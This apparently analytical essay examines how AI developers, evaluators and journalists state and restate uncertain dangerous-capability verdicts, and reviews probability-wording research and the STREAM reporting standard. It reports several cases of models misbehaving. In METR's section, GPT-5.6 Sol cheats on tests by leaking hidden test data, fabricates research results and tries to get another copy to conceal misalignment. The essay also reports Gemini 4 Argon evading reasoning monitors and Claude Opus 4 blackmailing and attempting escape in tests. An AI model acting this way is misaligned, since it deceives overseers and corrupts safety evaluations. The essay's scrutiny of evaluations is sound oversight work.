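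The third threshold, for stealth and situational awareness, is one of the tracked capability levels that Google introduced in April 2026 for harms that are significant but less than severe. A model reaches it if it is good enough at evading oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's finding on Argon adds a second layer of uncertainty, because Google can't rule out that the model is approaching this threshold.

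The stealth verdict also weakens Google's earlier reassurance that Gemini 3 Pro was very unlikely to cause severe harm. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google judged that it was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It had passed one of four stealth tests and three of 11 awareness tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored almost 100% on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. To offer the same reassurance about Argon, Google would need evidence that the tendency had gone or that its monitoring would catch the model. thezvi reports that Argon can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

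Google's verdict on AI research is firmer. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in a heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next finding is that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings are compatible. If programming takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole project speeds up by only 25%, which may or may not be "significant" depending on the definition. Google is in a good position to observe any acceleration because it can measure its own progress instead of inferring it from a benchmark.

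thezvi praises the length of the report, 217 pages, but found that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant. He thinks the growing reliance on overall judgement works only if a company has a strong safety culture.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's best-known negative finding is that Llama 3 405B lacked "breakthrough exploitation capabilities". Stein-Perlman criticised the tests behind this finding for giving models too few tools. Llama 4's model card was brief. Fortune reported that it was about as long and detailed as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that AI safety experts criticised both.

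Meta has since become more explicit. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi groups the documentation for Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in April 2026, with more recent reports that set out thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations. He also sees a drawback in these formats, because developers compress their internal evidence into a scorecard or threshold statement and then tie it to a company policy. A reader can check that the policy contains the threshold, but the report may omit the hardest step, which is getting from the evidence to what the score means.

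xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has organised its reports largely around how its models behave. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company divides the main risks into malicious use and loss of control, and undertakes to reduce them by evaluating behaviour and adding safeguards. This can produce a different kind of negative finding, because a model that refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a weapon may still know how to answer all 100.

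xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers ability as well, with separate assessments for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. For each risk, xAI undertakes to describe "our evaluation methodology and results". Those don't amount to a verdict unless xAI also states a cut-off. Scores without a verdict have one advantage, which is that nobody can quote them as a finding of safety. They leave the judgement to readers, who usually know less about the test than the developer does.

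### Outside findings in developers' reports

Much independent testing reaches the public only through the company that made the model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google summarised the work of several outside groups without naming them. On radiological and nuclear risks, the testers rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades from minimal to catastrophic. On chemical and biological risks, they found it might save trained users time but offered minimal, and sometimes negative, benefit to people with less training.

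Google considered all these findings consistent with its own. They may be, but the testers' "moderate" and Google's "level not reached" are on different scales, and comparing them requires knowing where Google's level falls on the testers' scale. The testers had also used a slightly earlier version of the model.

Readers can learn even less when a developer leaves out the findings. Anthropic did this with the UK and US government analyses of Claude Opus 4 and chemical weapons, so readers can't tell from the public verdict whether the UK's AI Security Institute expressed strong confidence or serious doubts.

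Evaluators can avoid this by publishing their own reports. SecureBio does so for some of its assessments, and promises to say when limited access affected its judgement of a model's risk. METR published a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in summer 2026, which shows how much readers learn when an evaluator explains a measurement that went wrong.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

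METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and records which ones it completes.

METR (2026) got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

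| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and puts the result far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. All three estimates could also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

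METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. The conclusion also depends on the premise, which METR did not state, that those models can't fully automate AI research. Any error in that premise would carry over to the conclusion about Sol.

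The benchmark scores are stronger evidence than the trend. If Sol also cheated on those tests, its scores would be too high, so unremarkable scores would still count against an extraordinary ability. The scores would make Sol look less capable than it is if it had underperformed on purpose, or if OpenAI had shared an unrepresentative selection. The trend would have supported the same conclusion before anyone tested Sol, so it can't reveal a model that breaks the trend.

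The conclusion is still plausible. Full automation is a very high bar, and under METR's usual rule even the upper end of the interval is only 40 hours, about one working week. But the conclusion rests mostly on what was already known about AI in mid-2026, and only slightly on METR's own tests of this model.

METR was more explicit about what could change its mind on misalignment. OpenAI had shared reports of incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, since this suggested it would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that only deep access to a developer's internal systems could show whether such a model had improved or was hiding its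 misbehaviour.

### Two verdicts on one model

OpenAI published its own verdict in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two weeks after METR's. OpenAI treated Sol and two smaller models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but on AI self-improvement it wrote that "None of them reach our High threshold".

| | METR, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, 9 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Critical | High |
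| Wording | "we do not believe" | "None of them reach" |
| Cheating | Highest detected rate among public models tested with the same set-up | Acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results |
| Who could block publication | OpenAI, for conclusions based on non-public information | OpenAI |

METR presents its verdict as a judgement ("we do not believe"), while OpenAI presents it as a fact. METR also listed what it had access to, including a version of Sol without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card.

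METR also disclosed the limits of its independence. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR's informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone at their request. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

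METR, the outside evaluator, stated its uncertainty and access more fully than OpenAI did in its verdict. But METR gave the most detail about a measurement it then set aside. It didn't name the benchmarks it relied on, give their scores, or say what score would have changed its conclusion. Readers can still see from METR's account that its verdict depends heavily on OpenAI's data, which they couldn't have learned from a bare "does not meet the Critical threshold".

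METR's verdict also can't confirm OpenAI's, because the thresholds differ. A model could be useful enough to reach High but fall well short of the full automation that Critical requires. In that case, METR's negative verdict on AI research would be right and OpenAI's would be wrong, but a reader who saw both might think they agreed.

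## How journalists and policymakers read "cannot rule out"

Most people learn of a developer's finding from a news story. The reporter has to compress a hedged sentence into a headline and an opening paragraph, often within hours, and may leave out the doubt or reverse its direction. About twenty stories show how this happens. They cover Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's statement on Astra in August 2026. The sample is illustrative, so it can't show how common any misreading is.

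### Claude Opus 4 in the news

Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold for ASL-3. A CNBC story carried by the Texas station NBC DFW kept this wording almost intact. Its opening paragraph mentions only the tighter controls, but the summary above it says Anthropic "hadn't determined if Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark" and was taking precautions.

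A day later, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported this doubt as a finding. It said that Anthropic was classifying the model as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" But that level, ASL-3, is a set of safeguards, and a developer can apply safeguards without knowing that they are necessary, just as a hospital may isolate a patient before the test results arrive. Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion, because it did not redefine its levels as sets of safeguards until October 2024.

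Digital Watch's *Anthropic flags serious risks in the latest Claude Opus 4 AI model* similarly calls ASL-3 "a category denoting elevated risk". It gives the model's "initial ability to generate content related to bio-weapons" as one reason for the decision. Many harmless models can generate such content, but the threshold concerned whether a model could significantly help people trying to make a weapon.

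Fortune (2025) reversed Anthropic's statement, citing a spokesperson and writing that the company "hasn't ruled out" that Opus 4 could meet the ASL-2 threshold. This may be literally true, since Anthropic had said it might relax the safeguards after further tests. But Anthropic was unsure whether it could exclude danger, while Fortune's sentence suggests that the model should be presumed dangerous, with only a remote possibility that it is safe. If Anthropic had put the chance that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards at 20%, both statements would be true, yet Fortune's readers would probably guess a figure far above 50%.

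Crouse (2025) gave a more reassuring account in a TechRepublic story, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Crouse wrote that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold for the stronger protections, and then that Anthropic couldn't rule out level 3 risks. Only the second statement is accurate, because Anthropic had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. The word "future-proofs" in the headline also suggests that any danger lies with later models.

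Some coverage linked the safeguards to a danger other than the one they were meant to address. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* opens by connecting Anthropic's caution to escape attempts, blackmail and whistleblowing in tests. It then correctly explains that ASL-3 is aimed at weapons, but its opening omits the doubt about the weapons threshold. Anthropic's own summary of its system card describes tests for misaligned behaviour, then says that the choice of ASL-3 was "informed by the testing described here". A hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic chose ASL-3 because of the blackmail test.

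### What Jared Kaplan told TIME

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the decision in an interview with TIME. Perrigo's article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, begins with Kaplan's view that today's newest AI models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons. This wording keeps the uncertainty but extends a judgment about one model to a whole generation.

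Kaplan made three claims of different strength. He said Opus 4 had done better in tests than earlier models and Google search at helping novices with biological weapons, which is a positive finding but only a comparative one. He also said that someone could try to make "something like COVID" and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He then said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but added that it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule the risk out.

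These claims are compatible because a model can be clearly more helpful than its predecessor without anyone knowing whether the help is enough to matter. But Kaplan's "for sure", like "definitively" in Anthropic's announcement, excludes very little, and he gave no probability. He did explain why a small probability might be enough, pointing out that most terrorist attacks might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions.

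TIME published the story, removed it and put it back on the same day, apparently because of a mix-up over time zones, so Kaplan's remarks began to circulate before Anthropic had announced the model. Obsolete picked up the early version and reported that safety evaluators "found it may be able to assist novices" in building bioweapons. The evaluators had found an improvement and had not ruled out a dangerous ability, but "found" suggests they had discovered something about the ability itself, despite the "may".

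Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* repeated both the COVID remark and the disclaimer, under a headline that also mentioned biological weapons. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic had classified the model as "a level three risk", then quoted the COVID remark, and only afterwards explained that the company wasn't certain. TIME had reported that Opus 4 advised novices more effectively than earlier models did, but The American Bazaar wrote that Opus 4 was more likely than earlier models to be able to advise novices. The change was probably accidental, but it brought the sentence closer to Anthropic's verdict, which was about whether the model had crossed a threshold.

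### Astra in the news

News reports better preserved the doubt in OpenAI's sentence of 7 August 2026, "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The Reuters report republished by Asharq Al-Awsat as *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* kept it in both the headline and the opening. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) kept it in the headline. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* both use the words "cannot rule out" in their first sentence.

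ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) has the best explanation for ordinary readers. It says that OpenAI was "no longer confident that the model is below" its highest category, and had issued a warning rather than a final verdict. This makes clear that OpenAI's statement describes what the company knows, and that the company used to be more confident.

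Bloomberg's story, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), opens with a system "found to be significantly more adept" at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had indeed reported significant advances, but that finding compares Astra with earlier models. The doubt about the threshold appears in the story's next paragraph.

Other headline writers avoided the difficulty by reporting what OpenAI did, as in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* (Chen, 2026). The page description for Chen's story keeps the phrase "rule out critical cyber capabilities" but names Meta as the developer.

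Even careful stories expressed less doubt further into the text. In the introduction to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Astra "may be able to break into hardened systems on its own". She later described OpenAI's measures as following the framework's rules "for a model this capable", which treats the open question as settled. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown, but the rule on halting development applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI hadn't found that Astra had. Asharq Al-Awsat's Reuters text mentions "outside expert assessments", but OpenAI had written only "expert assessments". If the experts were OpenAI's own staff, the added word makes the evidence look more independent than it was.

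### How the doubt wore off in eleven days

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, but OpenAI did not make a positive finding until 1 September. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* covered the same changes while OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, so it also appeared before the finding.

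OpenAI made the mistake easy by writing in its announcement that it had "determined" that Astra "may have" this level of capability. A reader who misses the word "may" would come away with the claim Fortune printed. Forlini also attributes to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, a statement that begins with "the fact that Astra met" the threshold. Those words are outside the quotation marks, so they may be a paraphrase. If Pachocki did say this in the briefing, he went further than his company's document, and Fortune reported him correctly.

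OpenAI changed the wording slightly each time it restated its August verdict. On 18 August, "cannot rule out" became "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI referred to its "earlier assessment that Astra might reach" the Critical level. "Preliminary evidence" is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out", which would be true even of a model nobody had tested. OpenAI did have such evidence in August, so the 18 August wording was fair and arguably more informative. "Might reach" is less precise, because it could refer to what Astra would become after more training.

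The difference between "may have" and "has" also affects whether OpenAI kept its promises. If OpenAI had determined by 18 August that Astra was Critical, its partial pause looks like a breach of the framework's halt rule. If it had only failed to exclude the possibility, the rule didn't yet apply.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026) still used "couldn't rule out the possibility". But it also took Sam Altman's general remark about capabilities outpacing safety work as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. As with Opus 4 and blackmail, the article attached a verdict about one danger to another.

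The table sorts the stories by their first statement about the threshold or safety level. Fortune's reversed sentence on Opus 4 appears under danger because it presents danger as the default.

| Treatment of the doubt | Opus 4, May 2025 | Astra, 7–10 August 2026 | Astra, from 18 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | Perrigo, NBC DFW, Xataka On | Asharq Al-Awsat, Axios, SiliconANGLE, Mint, ETV Bharat, The Straits Times, Constantin, Chen | Axios |
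| Turned into danger | Axios, Digital Watch, Fortune, The American Bazaar | None | Forlini, eWeek |
| Turned into reassurance | Crouse | None | None |
| Left out of the opening | The Decoder | None | None |

The first Astra stories may have done better because OpenAI's sentence was short and quotable. Anthropic's was longer, came with a product launch, and competed with the blackmail test for coverage. Anthropic had also put Opus 4 in a numbered level, which looks like a rating, while OpenAI had not yet given Astra a new level. With so few stories, chance could also account for much of the difference.

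### How policymakers restate the verdicts

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) preserves the companies' uncertainty, stating only that their tests in 2025 could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This sentence combines findings that the companies worded differently. OpenAI, for example, said it lacked "definitive evidence" about ChatGPT agent, which leaves open how close the evidence came to being definitive. But "could not rule out" is a reasonable summary of OpenAI's finding, since the company adopted the stronger safeguards.

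The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), by a working group convened by the state's governor, goes further. It concludes that evidence had grown since the group's March draft that AI models contribute to weapons risks involving novices, citing jumps in capability that the companies themselves had reported. At the time, OpenAI's formal finding on o3 was still negative, and Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed its threshold. The report's statement can still be true, because even a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability is a risk. But a legislator could easily read "contribute to weapons risks" as "help people make weapons", which no developer had established.

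OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, changes "could not exclude" to "revealed". It says internal and external assessments of Astra "revealed it may" find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own. It also says OpenAI paused Astra's development, although the company paused only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that the database doesn't represent its official views. Still, an official who searches the database for precedents will find this version before OpenAI's.

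Politicians who commented that week said little about the verdict. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. The statement doesn't indicate whether the government shared OpenAI's doubts.

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story that the Democratic congressman put on his website, is more explicit. It opens with the threat that Astra "potentially poses" and gives OpenAI's wording in its fourth paragraph. It also quotes Lieu's case for the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Lieu made that case the day before OpenAI's announcement and based it on break-ins that models had already carried out, so it doesn't depend on settling what Astra could do.

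Policymakers can also act on a possibility without treating it as a fact. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends biosecurity measures because AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens. That possibility is enough to justify screening synthetic DNA orders, since screening costs little compared with a pandemic. Justifying a ban on a particular model would require a better estimate of what that model can do.

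### A warning, caution or marketing

People also disagree about why developers publish such sentences. OpenAI presented its August statement as a warning, writing that it wanted to be transparent about a "potential shift in capabilities". On this reading, developers publish them to tell outsiders that the evidence has changed and that they should prepare.

Others at the companies have emphasised precaution. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" when it was unsure, and Constantin reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote about Astra, "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution". A precaution may be sensible even if the danger remains improbable, so it doesn't imply, as a warning does, that the danger has become more likely.

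A less flattering version of this reading is that companies write "cannot rule out" for legal protection. The phrase lets a company protect itself in case the model later turns out to be dangerous, without admitting that it is. None of the people quoted in these stories argues for this reading. It also fits May 2025 rather poorly, because, as Perrigo notes, a company that broke its own safety policy at the time faced no external penalty except possible damage to its reputation. The reading has become more plausible since California began to penalise materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

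The cynical reading is that developers benefit from suggesting their models are dangerous. A model that might be able to break into hardened systems sounds powerful, and fear may also lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation a month later. Both were responding to other statements by Anthropic, so their accusations are not evidence of what the company meant in its verdict on Opus 4.

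The burdens that companies take on after a "cannot rule out" verdict are some evidence that the verdict is not pure marketing. OpenAI delayed research on Astra and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it covers. Anthropic risked annoying customers with its classifiers, and Kaplan told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers". But companies also pay for advertising, so these burdens count against the marketing reading only if they outweigh the value of the publicity. OpenAI gave its story to Axios first, and on the same day Altman wrote that he hoped the delay would be short. This is consistent with a publicity campaign, but also with a company that had to explain a delay.

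Later events are better evidence. OpenAI's later tests of Astra produced working exploits against real software, so the August sentence was a justified warning. Anthropic apparently never announced whether Opus 4 had passed its threshold, so that verdict is still compatible with every reading.

It would take more than one case to establish a pattern. Suppose developers said they could not rule out a dangerous ability in 20 models, and later found out whether each model had it. If 12 did, the next such statement would be a serious warning. If only one did, the phrase would indicate a low probability, and developers might be using it out of either precaution or legal habit. One could tell which by comparing the wording with the test results. A developer that uses the same sentence for models with very different scores is probably protecting itself.

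Internal documents would be more direct evidence. If staff wrote down a probability before lawyers and publicists saw the draft, a later reader could check who changed the wording and in which direction. A change from "probably has" to "cannot rule out" would suggest legal caution, while a change from "very unlikely" to "cannot rule out" just before a launch would suggest marketing. The readings can also all be true at once, since a company may be worried, careful about its liability and pleased with the attention.

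### Experiments on words for probability

Psychologists have studied for decades how people interpret verbal statements of uncertainty. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The panel defined "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Some participants saw only the words, some also saw the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range inside each sentence.

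Participants typically took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Having the table didn't solve the problem, but printing the ranges in the sentence brought the answers closer to what the panel meant. Budescu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Across these samples, people interpreted the panel's words as closer to 50% than intended, and putting numbers beside the words reduced the error.

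Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numerical range appears right beside the term. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, tested 924 people on terms that US intelligence agencies use. When the range followed the term in brackets, 66% of interpretations on average matched the official meaning, compared with 32% when readers had no guide. Putting the range in a table that opened with a click, or in a note that appeared under the cursor, did not substantially improve accuracy. A developer that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to miss the definition.

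If readers treat "cannot rule out" like the climate terms, they may also interpret it as a probability closer to 50% than the developer meant. They would then be too alarmed when a developer means 5% and not alarmed enough when it means 90%. This is a guess, because the climate terms state a probability directly, while "cannot rule out" describes the limits of the evidence.

Two phrases can also convey the same probability and still lead to different decisions. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun asked people whether a patient should try a treatment. Roughly nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People assigned similar probabilities to both phrases, around 30%, but "some possibility" draws attention to success and "quite uncertain" to failure.

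The developers' phrases differ in the same way, with "cannot rule out" emphasizing the danger and "no definitive evidence" its absence. OpenAI used both about GPT-5.3-Codex, so a reporter could make the same verdict sound alarming or reassuring by accurately quoting only one of them. Anthropic later wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" the ability in Opus 4. This wording also emphasizes the danger, but it is a weaker statement than "cannot rule out", since a company might lack confidence because of a remaining 3% chance.

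Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that speakers use "can" for extreme possible outcomes, while listeners believe those outcomes are fairly probable. If this carries over to AI, people who read "the model can help novices build weapons" would think such help is fairly likely, even if the writer had only a rare case in mind.

Some developers may fear that people will trust them less if they state their uncertainty in numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, five experiments with 5,780 people in total. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. But the experiments used facts such as unemployment and migration figures. A stated 30% chance that a product could help someone make a biological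 weapon might worry people far more.

There seems to be no published experiment that shows people an AI developer's verdict and measures what probability they infer from it. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give different groups the same announcement with "cannot rule out", "no definitive evidence", "may have" or a numerical range, then ask how likely the danger is and whether the developer should release the model. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 200 people per version would be enough to detect a 7-point difference between average answers with 80% power. The sample should include journalists and legislative staff, because they decide what other people read.

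In the climate experiments, Budescu and colleagues could score each answer against the climate panel's own definitions. A similar experiment on "cannot rule out" could measure how much readers disagree with one another, but no developer has published a probability for the phrase. Researchers would need the developer to reveal what it meant before they could tell whether readers are right.

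## Proposed standards for stating what a negative result excludes

Developers could make their verdicts easier to check by writing down, before a test, which scores would rule out a dangerous ability. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, gives credit for doing this. None of its eight authors works for an AI company. One works independently, and the others come from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. The 23 experts who commented on drafts included staff from AI companies, government, civil society and universities.

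### Twenty-eight criteria for a model report

STREAM's 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A model report gets 0, 0.5 or 1 point for each criterion. Half a point requires everything STREAM lists as the minimum, and a full point also requires all or most of a longer list.

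Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. For example, three apply to tests with human graders and another three to tests with an AI grader. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion, presumably every one that applies.

The first version of the standard covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, whether graded by people or software. It measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for a useless test that it described perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Developers also get credit only for what is in the model report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

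### The criteria that govern a verdict

Six of the criteria largely determine whether a reader can tell what a negative result excludes.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of a score | Whether a score on this test could be strong evidence that the ability is present or absent | The score ranges, the reason for them, and whether the developer set them before the run |
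| Elicitation | The prompts, sampling method, tools and supporting software | A detailed description, including limits on time or text length |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Conclusion | The verdict on ability and risk, and its effect on the developer's decisions | How much each test contributed, and any other important evidence |
| Falsification | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered these conditions publicly or with a credible outsider |
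| Disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disagreements arose | What they were and how the developer dealt with them |

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues wrote an invented passage that would earn full marks. Their example for explaining what a score means uses the laboratory-troubleshooting test described earlier. A score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level skill, but a higher score, even 95%, would only lead to harder tests because this test alone can't show that a model has the skill.

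The imaginary developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers probably wouldn't need, which could undermine the verdict. A model that gets 20% of those questions and 70% of the rest right scores 55% overall. By the stated rule it lacks the skill, even though it scores above 60% on the relevant questions.

A developer that did not set its cut-off in advance can still get the full point if it says so, because readers will at least know to be suspicious.

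The passages on elicitation are specific about effort. In one, six researchers work on the model for eight weeks and outside specialists add another 120 hours. In a separate example, an invented model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software, and reaches 63.7% when it also gets more resources and the developer counts the best of five attempts. If the 60% cut-off applied to this test, the first two results would exclude the ability and the third would not. Under another STREAM criterion, developers must publish such comparisons or say that they made none.

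The criterion on uncertainty is weaker than it looks, because confidence intervals can measure different things. Some show how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends an interval that shows how much the score would vary with a different set of similar questions. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, the recommended interval runs from 74% to 89%.

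The second kind of interval matters more for a rule-out test. If a model gets 55 of 100 questions right, that interval runs from about 45% to 64%. The score is below the cut-off of 60%, but the model might well exceed it on another hundred questions. If the model gives the same answers on every run, the first kind of interval would have no width. STREAM lets the developer choose the measure, so either interval could earn the point.

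### From the evidence to a conclusion

A developer has to rank its evidence to get full marks for its conclusion. In the example, a trial with novices is the primary evidence, attempts by experts to misuse the model are important, and two written tests count for less. A reader who doubts one of the written tests can see that the conclusion hardly depends on it. The example also lists as "important evidence" internal tests that are too sensitive to describe, so readers have to take them on trust.

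The verdict in this example passage is vague. It describes the invented model's abilities as "approaching but not yet exceeding human expert levels on most dimensions". "Approaching", which Google also used in its verdict on Gemini 4 Argon, doesn't indicate how close the model is to expert level, and "most dimensions" leaves open whether it already exceeds experts on the one that matters. STREAM requires developers to state a conclusion and support it, but has no rule about how precise the wording must be.

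The falsification conditions make up for much of this. In the example, the developer tells two government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
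- It causes a major increase in the threat in four or more internal scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stricter safeguards.

Outsiders can check whether the developer followed this rule, and they can criticise the rule itself. For example, a model that raised novices' success by 50 points and beat the experts on every benchmark would keep its lower rating if it met none of the other three conditions. One of those conditions concerns safeguards, so good safeguards could keep the rating low for a model with a dangerous ability, even though the rating is supposed to be about ability. Outsiders cannot make these objections if a developer publishes only the final rating.

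Developers may still change their interpretation after registering it, as long as they acknowledge the change. This is sensible because a test may turn out to be faulty, but it means that registration only makes changes visible and does not prevent them.

Readers could learn something about probability from the disagreement criterion even if a developer publishes no number. In the example, three of the eight safety team members object to the rating. One wants stricter safeguards as a precaution, another wants to spend four to six more weeks attacking the safeguards, and the third expects later improvements to push the model over the threshold within three months. Two of three outside experts then side with the majority. A reader would be right to trust this verdict less than a unanimous one with the same wording.

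If no disagreement arose, the developer has to say so and explain how it would have handled one. Outsiders can hardly check this, so this criterion depends more on the developer's honesty than the others do.

### Uplift trials and cyber tests

Version 1 of STREAM was still current in October 2025, according to Reed and colleagues. Its developers invited others to update it and thought it would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A version for cyber tests would need stricter rules on the number of attempts, because an attacker can often easily repeat an attempt. A developer that reported a 5% success rate would then also have to say what happens when someone tries a hundred times.

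More general guidance already applies to cyber benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) announces the US standards agency's draft guidance on testing language models and AI agents, including how to analyse and report the results. One recommended practice is headed "Report Qualified Claims". In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, which wants independent certification of AI agents, welcomes this practice but objects that it is aimed at technical readers, although insurers and regulators also rely on such claims. It suggests adding guidance on explaining results and their limits to people who may not understand confidence intervals.

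Uplift trials need additional rules because their results depend on the participants as well as the model. STREAM gives only preliminary advice on these trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. Many interviewees found written planning tasks "highly dubious" as a stand-in for a realistic attack. Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4 used a written planning task.

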